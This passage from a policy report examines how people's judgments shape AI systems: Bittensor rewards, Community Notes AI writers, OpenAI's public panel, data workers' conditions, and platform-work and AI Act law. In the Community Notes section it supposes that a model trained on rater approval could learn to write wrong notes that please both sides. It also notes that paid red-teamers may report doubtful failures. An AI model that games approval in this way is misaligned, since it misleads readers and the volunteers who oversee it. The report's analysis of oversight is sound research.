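Lui and Sun also measured how closely rewards followed stake and performance, using a correlation where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. Among miners, reward had a correlation of 0.5 to 0.8 with stake, but only 0.1 to 0.3 with performance. They measured performance by the "trust" score that validators give to miners, so the study shows that rewards were only weakly related to validators' ratings of quality. It could not show whether those ratings were accurate. Lui and Sun work for FLock.io,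 another decentralized AI company, and may benefit from criticism of Bittensor.

The data end on February 12, 2025, the day before Bittensor changed how it divides new tokens among subnets. Each subnet now has its own token. At first, a subnet's share of new tokens depended on the price of its own token. Since November 2025, it has depended on how much TAO investors are moving into the subnet. In theory, investors will back the subnets that do useful work.

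Maymin shows that prices also move for reasons unrelated to usefulness. Each subnet's token trades against a pool of TAO, and when someone puts new TAO into the pool,

percentage rise in price ≈ 2 × new TAO / TAO already in the pool

Ten new TAO raise the price by about 2% in a pool of 1,000 and by 0.2% in a pool of 10,000. Small subnets' tokens did in fact gain about 1% a day more than large ones. Bittensor halved the supply of new tokens in December 2025, and the daily gap fell from 1.17 to 0.51 percentage points, close to the halving that the formula predicts. A rising token is therefore poor evidence that a subnet's AI is any good. (Maymin co-owns a project on the network.)

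Bittensor has produced models, though. One subnet rewarded whoever had the best language model, and its builders acknowledge in *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* (2025) that these "winner-takes-all" payments encouraged participants to hoard their models. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2025) describes a better scheme, in which anyone could propose changes to one shared model. A program measured the model's error before and after each change and paid for the improvement, which is close to payment by marginal contribution. The scheme also had to check that participants were not submitting the same work. It trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model.

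Bittensor can reward quality when a program can measure it, but evidence up to early 2025 suggests that it mostly rewarded wealth when validators had to judge quality themselves.

RentAHuman, a site launched in February 2026, lets AI agents hire people. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) found 303 listings on the site, which advertised 539,000 registered workers. Requesters had marked 37 listings as completed, but 35 of those showed no worker hired. In May, *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) counted 779 task listings. The site labeled 72 of them as coming from agents or bots, and 404 were already cancelled. Neither audit had data on payments or finished work, so there is no sound evidence yet that agents hire many people this way.

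### Community Notes

Community Notes, the fact-checking system on the social network X, lets AI write notes that add context to misleading posts, but people make the final decision. Volunteers rate proposed notes, and X shows a note to everyone only if volunteers who usually disagree with each other find it helpful.

The system works out who usually disagrees from their past ratings, using a formula of this kind:

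predicted rating = baseline + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant)

Suppose 80 raters lean one way and 20 the other. A partisan note pleases 90% of the larger group and 10% of the smaller, or 74 raters in total. A neutral note pleases 70% of each group, or 70 raters, so a majority vote would favour the partisan note. If the two groups have viewpoints of +1 and −1, and we ignore the first two terms, the partisan note's ratings fit a helpfulness of 0.5 and a slant of 0.4, since 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9 and 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1. The neutral note has a helpfulness of 0.7 and no slant, so it ranks higher on helpfulness. This rule gives the smaller group much more influence than a majority vote does, although one dissenter still can't stop a note.

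*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposed that AI should write notes too, and that developers should train it on the community's ratings. X opened the system to AI writers in September 2025. Each one has to pass automated quality checks on 50 trial notes before volunteers see its work. After that, the number of notes it may submit each day depends on

hit rate = (notes rated helpful − notes rated unhelpful) / notes with enough ratings

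An AI writer with 15 helpful and five unhelpful notes out of 100 has a hit rate of 10% and may submit 50 notes a day. With a hit rate of 20%, it may submit 500.

Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI, report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* that their own AI writer produced 41% of all notes proposed in June 2026 and 52% of those that raters found helpful. The AI writer uses a version of Grok given extra training on Community Notes data. This is the clearest case here of volunteers' judgments changing a model, and the same volunteers then decide whether the public sees what that model writes.

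Raters see only a small part of the AI writer's output. Over four weeks, the writer received 682,889 posts from the largest feed, drafted notes for 76,787 and submitted notes for 8,981. Other models, some trained to predict what raters would like, rejected the rest of the drafts. Raters found a note helpful on 946 posts. Another model deletes submitted notes that get poor early ratings, sometimes after only three.

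This filtering saves volunteers a lot of time, but predictions of their opinions have replaced most of their actual opinions. If the filters wrongly reject a certain kind of note, raters will never see notes of that kind and cannot correct the mistake. X could measure such mistakes by sending raters a random sample of the rejected drafts.

The raters do not seem to approve notes automatically, as they found a note helpful on only about a tenth of the posts for which the AI writer submitted one. But a note can also fail because too few people rate it. A note needs about ten ratings to be shown publicly, and 54% of undecided notes had fewer.

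Agreement between opponents also doesn't prove that a note is true. Miller and colleagues cite 2024 research that found 97% of a sample of notes about COVID-19 and vaccines entirely accurate, but X had no AI writers then. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), Haiwen Li and Michiel Bakker found that their AI writer's notes beat the human average, as judged by raters. SpaceXAI's writer also learns from raters' verdicts. A model trained on approval might learn to write wrong notes that please both sides, and only regular checks by people outside the system would reveal it.

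Biased raters can also manipulate the system, according to research cited in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026). The paper itself studies a newer feature, Collaborative Notes, in which an AI drafts a note and revises it after volunteers suggest changes.

The suggestions helped, since raters scored the later versions higher than the first drafts. The AI adopted 38% of criticisms of its sources but only about 1% of suggestions based on personal values. It adopted 4% of comments that objected to the use of AI, a complaint that rewriting a note cannot resolve.

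Only 1.8% of collaborative notes were rated helpful, compared with 14.1% of notes written by AI alone and 9.0% of those written by people. The main obstacle was a shortage of raters, with a median of five per collaborative note and 23 per human note. Only 41% of the people who rated a first version came back to rate the second, and most participants were already experienced contributors. Apparently, far fewer people will help edit a note for free than will rate one.

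### OpenAI's public panel

OpenAI's public Model Spec describes how the company's models are meant to behave. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI recruited a panel of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States, and asked them what its models should do.

Without reading the Model Spec, the participants each looked at five to 20 requests on which reasonable people might disagree, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained their choices. OpenAI then had a model, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. Participants agreed with the model about 80% of the time. They disagreed most about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

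The 80% agreement is weaker support for the Model Spec than it appears. OpenAI acknowledges that the model doing the ranking had already learned from human preference data, so its rankings may have matched participants' rankings because of that training rather than the document. Ranking the answers with the same model but without the Model Spec would show how much the document contributed.

OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes in two ways. A model searched for patterns and wrote new rules that would have raised the agreement rate, and a researcher read the responses and wrote proposals by hand. The model could handle far more responses, but the researcher noticed things it missed. For one conversation, the researcher inferred that participants would want the AI to recognize an indirect sign of suicidal intent.

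OpenAI's staff then reviewed the proposals, adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports that the update concerned guidelines for generating political content. OpenAI was most willing to clarify its wording, less willing to change a principle, and least willing to change its highest-level rules. OpenAI said it was cautious partly because participants judged single answers, and a rule that seems harmless in one conversation might allow political manipulation on a large scale.

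That is a sensible reason, but it means participants had the least influence over the most important rules. OpenAI also did not ask them whether the final proposals reflected what they meant. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes exercises like this one as a way to "help keep humanity in control", but the company kept control in this first attempt and participants only gave advice.

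### What a handful of cases can show

| Case | Who judged, and for what pay | How judgments were combined | Main weakness | Effect on models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yupp | The public, for credits | Leaderboard, and data sold to developers | Careful feedback was hard to recognise | Unknown |
| Arena | Volunteers | Bradley-Terry scores | Developers could test many versions and publish one | Can influence which version a developer releases |
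| Bittensor | Validators, for tokens | Median weighted by stake | Large holders dominate | Participants have trained several models |
| Community Notes | Volunteers | Agreement across viewpoints | Models filter what raters see | Ratings helped train a version of Grok |
| OpenAI's panel | About 1,000 recruits (pay not stated) | A model's analysis, then staff review | OpenAI chose the questions and the changes | Changed the written rules |

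Community Notes is a working example of a large group of volunteers deciding what an AI system publishes while their ratings also train it. The same design might not work for medical advice or computer code, where most volunteers could not tell a good answer from a bad one.

Yupp's failure is weak evidence that volunteers work better than paid users. Arena, which relied on volunteers, had a two-year head start, and Yupp had to earn enough from its data to satisfy investors. A platform could test the effect of payment directly by paying a random half of its raters and comparing how many planted errors each half catches.

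These cases also can't show how often open platforms fail, because they all attracted enough money or attention to leave a public record. The volunteers in these cases had no income to lose. Someone who rejects a Community Note can rate another one tomorrow, so their willingness to object is weak evidence of what people will do when they need the next assignment to pay the rent.

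## What data workers report, and what the law gives them

People who depend on data work for their income know best whether they can object to an instruction without putting that income at risk. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, reports a survey of 160 US data workers, conducted from April to July 2025, and interviews of about an hour with 15 of them. AWU-CWA is the Alphabet Workers Union, which organises workers at Google and its contractors, and TechEquity is an advocacy group. The respondents worked for 28 vendors, most often Telus, GlobalLogic, Scale AI and WeLocalize.

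TechEquity and AWU-CWA tried out their questions on union members, then posted the survey on social media and circulated it through workers' networks. The introduction to the survey form, *AI Raters/Data Workers Survey*, said the results would help organisations "working to build worker power". That probably attracted people with complaints. Suppose 2,000 of 10,000 workers are unhappy, and 4% of them answer a survey but only 1% of the others do. Each group then supplies 80 responses, so half of the respondents are unhappy although only a fifth of the workforce is.

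The results could also be biased in the opposite direction, because people who fear retaliation may not answer. A vendor's survey of its own contractors would miss everyone the vendor had dropped, and anyone reporting a problem would have to criticise the company that assigns their work. The percentages below therefore describe these 160 people and may be far off for data workers in general. The individual accounts are better evidence, because they show that certain things happen, though not how often.

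### Pay, waiting and the clock

The median respondent earned $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 a year. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and 26% spent more than eight. Only 30% said their employer paid for this time. Someone who earns $435 for 29 paid hours and waits another eight hours unpaid averages $11.76 an hour.

Independent contractors earned a median of about $21 an hour, roughly the same as full-time employees, while part-time employees earned $14.60. But 56% of contractors said they received no pay for training, compared with 10% of full-time employees. (The report gives contractors' share of the sample as 23% in one place and 19% in another.)

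Most respondents had to meet an average estimated time for each task, and more than half of those said it was often too short to do the task accurately. A Telus worker described having five minutes to check whether a YouTube video broke the rules, even if the video lasted three hours. A rater who took ten minutes to check more carefully would still be paid for only five, halving their hourly pay.

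A former worker on Outlier, a platform owned by Scale AI, said that contributors doing adversarial testing had two hours to make a model fail and earned nothing if it didn't. A tester who finds that the model resists every attack has learned something valuable but isn't paid for it, so she has a reason to report a doubtful failure. Unless the platform also records unsuccessful attempts, the developer can't tell how hard the model was to break.

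### Whether workers can use their judgment

AWU-CWA and TechEquity report that 87% of respondents regularly received tasks for which they had too little training. The detailed answers add up to 83%, with 46% saying this happened several times a week or more and 37% choosing "sometimes", which meant at least once a month.

Google used to encourage raters to skip answers that they lacked the expertise to judge. In late 2024 it began encouraging them to rate the parts they understood. A rater might be able to judge the grammar and layout of an answer about a drug but not the dose. Her rating could still be useful, but only if the developer knows which parts it covers.

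Andrew Lauzon, a GlobalLogic rater and union member, said that managers told raters who didn't know something to ask Gemini, Google's model, and move on. In the incentive theory above, contributors who copied an AI were cheating the buyer, but Lauzon says managers told raters to do it.

Workers' objections can also be wrong. One rater complained that a model had recommended ginkgo for tardive dyskinesia, a movement disorder caused by some psychiatric drugs, and called the claim "completely false". But a 2013 guideline from the American Academy of Neurology rated ginkgo extract as probably effective. The model may have overstated the evidence, but training it to reject the idea would have been a mistake. Contributors need to be able to object safely, and someone with the relevant knowledge needs to assess their objections.

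### Whether they can object

Only 14% of respondents found the requirements for staying in good standing completely clear. Almost a third had been suspended, usually without pay. One former Outlier worker lost access for three months over an unspecified breach of "community guidelines". Support replied with what looked like an automated template, and the suspension ended only because a manager who knew the worker stepped in.

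Another Outlier worker, an expert in business, said a reviewer without that expertise had marked down their answer. The worker said managers often avoided the work of a proper appeal and told people to raise their average by doing more tasks. An expert in that position would do better to give reviewers the answer they expect.

The report contains no clear case of someone losing work for judging an AI's answer differently. Clarkson Law Firm, which is suing Scale AI, alleges that workers who voice concerns about pay, conditions or "processes" are more likely to lose their positions. No court has tested that claim. A Texas worker with post-traumatic stress disorder said they kept quiet about disturbing material for fear of dismissal. The concern was about the worker's own health rather than a model's quality, but someone too afraid to raise it is unlikely to report problems with a model either.

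Many data workers also sign confidentiality agreements. In the interviews, workers complain that they can't describe their experience to the next employer. AWU-CWA and TechEquity want workers to be able to discuss their concerns in public. Under an agreement that forbids this, a worker who sees a dangerous answer can do little except tell the vendor, which wants to keep its client satisfied. One worker recalled a manager warning raters to get faster or lose their jobs, because the vendor had not yet won the project.

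Many respondents nevertheless wanted to stay in data work if pay and conditions improved. They valued working from home and choosing their hours, which let them care for children or manage an illness. A third reported a disability. Some enjoyed the work itself. A GlobalLogic rater liked becoming good at judging a model's accuracy, tone and relevance, until, without warning, she began getting different tasks every day. The change may also have given Google less accurate ratings, since the raters in the DeepMind experiments became more accurate with practice.

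### Kenya and the professionals

AWU-CWA and TechEquity conclude that American data workers face "similar working conditions" to those in poorer countries. Some of the problems are similar, but American workers are paid much more. Stanford Social Innovation Review relays Time magazine's report that Sama, a contractor to OpenAI, paid workers in Kenya as little as $1.32 an hour after tax. The workers read tens of thousands of passages, some describing murder and child abuse, so that ChatGPT could learn to filter out such text. The American median of $15 is over eleven times as much, although the American figure is before tax, and living costs are lower in Kenya. Time's report is good evidence of low pay and distressing work, but it doesn't establish whether the Kenyan workers could challenge a label they thought was wrong.

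The professionals Josh Dzieza interviewed for The Verge in 2026 could earn far more. In a passage that Longreads quotes, a playwright was making $10,000 a month, and a chemist had found gigs demonstrating poker and singing. But they too depended on what Dzieza calls each platform's "unique and mysterious recipe of productivity metrics".

Professionals also differ in how much they need the money. According to the extract in beSpacific's *Laid-off lawyers, history PhDs, scientists now part of a miserable gig economy*, Katya, the Mercor contributor, had moved into content marketing and found that AI had automated much of it. She was desperate when she answered an advertisement for copywriting at $45 an hour. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes others who do this work on top of a full-time job. A salaried lawyer can risk disputing a rubric, while someone in Katya's position may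 not be able to, even at the same hourly rate. Journalists' interviews can't show how many people are in each position, and reporters have reason to choose the most striking stories.

### Lawsuits in the United States

Independent contractors in the United States generally have no right to a minimum wage or overtime. Federal labor law protects employees who organise or complain together about their conditions, but not contractors who do the same. Several lawsuits claim that data companies call people contractors when the law would treat them as employees.

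California presumes that a worker is an employee unless the company proves all three parts of what lawyers call the ABC test:

- A: the company does not control how the person works
- B: the work is outside the company's usual business
- C: the person runs an independent business of the same kind

The second part is hard to meet for a company that sells labeled data and hires people to label it.

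Steve McKinney, a former contributor, sued Scale AI in December 2024. He alleged that Scale took screenshots of contributors' computers, cut their pay when tasks took longer than it had estimated and moved them to lower-paid projects without notice, according to King & Siegel's *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million Over Claims It Built Its AI Pipeline*. Scale denied liability but agreed to pay $12.5 million to people who had worked for it in California between December 2020 and February 2026. The court has preliminarily approved the settlement. King & Siegel, which represents employees, argues that similar companies face the same risk, but the settlement does not decide whether contributors are employees.

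Federal regulators have not settled the question either. The Department of Labor closed its investigation of Scale in May 2025 (Babu, 2025, *US Department of Labor closes investigation into Scale AI*). The same month, annotators brought a similar misclassification case against Surge AI in California, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Training Firm Surge AI Hit With Worker Misclassification Suit* (2025).

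A suit against Mercor followed in May 2026. *AI Startup Misclassified 30K Workers, Suit Says* (Koo, 2026) reports that it was brought in Texas on behalf of more than 30,000 people. In June, Mercor asked the judge to send the case to arbitration, according to *AI Startup Says Worker Must Arbitrate Misclassification Suit* (Morse, 2026). Arbitration is a private hearing, and agreements to arbitrate often require each worker to bring a separate claim. If the judge agrees, the public may never learn how the law applies to Mercor's contractors.

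Bindley (2026), in *Workers sue $10 billion AI startup for collecting and exposing personal data*, counted at least seven other lawsuits filed by late April after a data breach at Mercor. The plaintiffs say the breach exposed recorded job interviews, facial data and screenshots of workers' computers. They also allege that Mercor shared its monitoring data with clients and used interviews to train AI. Mercor strongly disputes what it calls "speculative claims". These cases could win contributors compensation and better privacy, but they could not give contributors a say in what models learn.

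### European and international rules on platform work

The EU's Platform Work Directive requires member states to presume that someone is an employee if a digital platform controls their work, unless the platform proves otherwise. It also requires platforms to explain how their algorithms manage people, and to have humans make or review decisions with major consequences for workers. *A window of opportunity at risk*, an article on Germany's plans, notes that the final text lets each country define much of what counts as control.

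Member states had until December 2, 2026 to put the directive into national law, but progress was slow. Germany was still drafting its law in May, according to DLA Piper's *Germany moves forward on transposing the Platform Work Directive (update)* (2026). In *Czech Republic progresses implementation of the Platform Work Directive*, Szabová (2026) expected the main Czech provisions to start on January 1, 2027. The delay matters because workers generally can't enforce an EU directive against a private company until national law gives effect to it.

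The directive covers online work, so it can apply to people who train models through a platform. The Czech draft would apply to platforms wherever they are based, as long as the workers are in Czechia. It would not help someone in Kenya who labels data for a European company. Its human review covers decisions about workers, such as suspensions, not the AI they help to train.

In June 2026, the conference of the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for labor standards, adopted Convention 193, the first binding global treaty on platform work. Human Rights Watch (2026) notes that the treaty covers data labeling. The vote was 406 to 8, with 36 abstentions. The United States voted against the convention, and Britain abstained. The negotiators had also planned a recommendation with more detailed guidance but ran out of time.

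De Stefano (2026), in *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)*, stresses that the convention also covers self-employed workers. To decide whether someone is an employee, governments must look mainly at how the person works and gets paid, even if the contract labels them self-employed. De Stefano assisted the workers' side in the negotiations and tends to read the text generously. The convention gives contractors less protection than employees in some respects. According to Human Rights Watch, governments must ensure a minimum wage for employees but need only consider one for other workers.

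Platform workers could ask for a written explanation of an automated decision that seriously harms them, and for a review with "appropriate" human involvement. These rights would have helped the Outlier worker whose account stayed suspended for three months, but probably not the business expert, because a person marked down the expert's answer. The rights would apply to the expert only if an automated system then used the low mark to cut the expert's pay or assignments.

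The convention binds only countries that ratify it. ILO conventions normally come into force a year after the second ratification, so this one is unlikely to bind anyone before the middle of 2027. Its definition of a platform may also limit whom it covers. De Stefano thinks it excludes simple job boards. SOMO, a Dutch research organisation, distinguishes platforms such as Mercor and Scale AI from outsourcing firms such as Telus and Sama, which typically employ or contract people to serve a client. Both sets of rules fit the platforms more easily than the outsourcing firms.

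### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 concerns people who supervise AI once it is in use. It requires makers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. They must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for over-reliance on its output, override that output and stop the system. Another article requires organisations that use such systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

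These duties would have started in August 2026, but the EU postponed them through amendments that took effect on July 27, according to the law firm Cooley. AKOS, a Slovenian regulator, says the rules for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring and credit, now apply from December 2, 2027. The rules for other high-risk systems apply from 2028.

One respondent to the AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey was doing work for Mercor, training a model to make hiring decisions as a recruiter would. If a European company used that model to screen applicants, Article 14 of the EU AI Act would cover the person at the company who oversees it, but not the person who trained it. The Act's rules on training data mention labeling, but they regulate data quality and give labelers no rights.

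Article 14 comes closer than the labor laws to requiring a meaningful role, because it requires overseers to have both understanding and the power to act. The law can require a stop button, but overseers may not use it. The Claude Code testers could refuse dangerous commands, yet they approved 86% of them. Article 14 also does not protect an overseer whose employer drops her for stopping the system too often.

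| Law | Position on December 5, 2026 | People who train models | People who supervise AI in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| US employment-status law | In force, but cases against data companies have settled or are undecided | Yes, if they work as employees | Yes, on the same terms |
| Platform Work Directive | Deadline has passed, with some national laws late | Yes, if they work in the EU through a platform | Only if they work through a platform |
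| ILO Convention 193 | Adopted, awaiting ratification | Yes, through platforms in countries that ratify | Only if they work through a platform |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Applies from December 2027 at the earliest | No | Yes, for high-risk systems |

### What bargaining and a right to report would add

Unions of data workers, unlike the data unions in earlier proposals, already exist and have won some improvements. AWU-CWA and TechEquity report that pay for some Google raters rose from as little as $10 an hour to $14 in 2023. In 2024 a group of Google contractors at Accenture signed a contract that requires 30 days' notice of layoffs and six weeks' severance, and bans software that records keystrokes and mouse movements.

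None of those terms lets a worker challenge a rubric, though they may make objecting easier, since someone with severance pay risks less by speaking up. A future contract could pay contributors for the time they spend on an objection, require a review by someone outside the project and guarantee their assignments in the meantime. Convention 193 would extend collective bargaining to self-employed platform workers, whom competition law in some countries treats as businesses and forbids from agreeing on prices.

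A right to report problems would matter most where a confidentiality agreement applies. Whistleblower laws usually protect people who report a breach of the law, but bad medical advice from a model may not break any law. Contributors would need permission to report such advice to the developer or a regulator without going through the vendor. The protection would have to cover honest mistakes, because otherwise the rater who objected to ginkgo would have been safer saying nothing.

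Employers have reasonable objections to some of this. Krista Pawloski, who works on Amazon Mechanical Turk, says the platform explains little about suspensions in order to keep out scammers. Telling people which answer got them suspended could reveal a gold question. An independent reviewer could examine the evidence without publishing it, and a reporting channel could likewise keep a client's product secret.

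Employers' representatives at the ILO argued for more flexible, less prescriptive rules. *ILO Adopts a Convention Governing Platform Workers*, by MacDonald, Wijekoon and Congiu, reports an objection that rules on automated management fall outside the organisation's mandate because they concern technology rather than labor. This objection is weak where software decides who gets work and pay. The concern about flexibility is stronger, because many workers share it. A platform that has to treat contributors as employees might fix their hours or hire fewer of them. Kirn Gill II, a Telus rater in Missouri, expected to lose the job when the state's minimum wage rose from $13.75 to $15.

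Handling objections also costs money. Suppose contributors object to 2% of a batch of 1,000 five-minute tasks, and each objection takes 15 minutes of the contributor's time and 15 of a reviewer's. That adds ten hours, or 12%, to an 83-hour job. A vendor that pays for those hours without the buyer's help could lose the contract to one that doesn't pay for them. This is a good reason to involve the buyers, as AWU-CWA and TechEquity propose. They want large technology companies to share legal liability with their subcontractors and take part in union negotiations.
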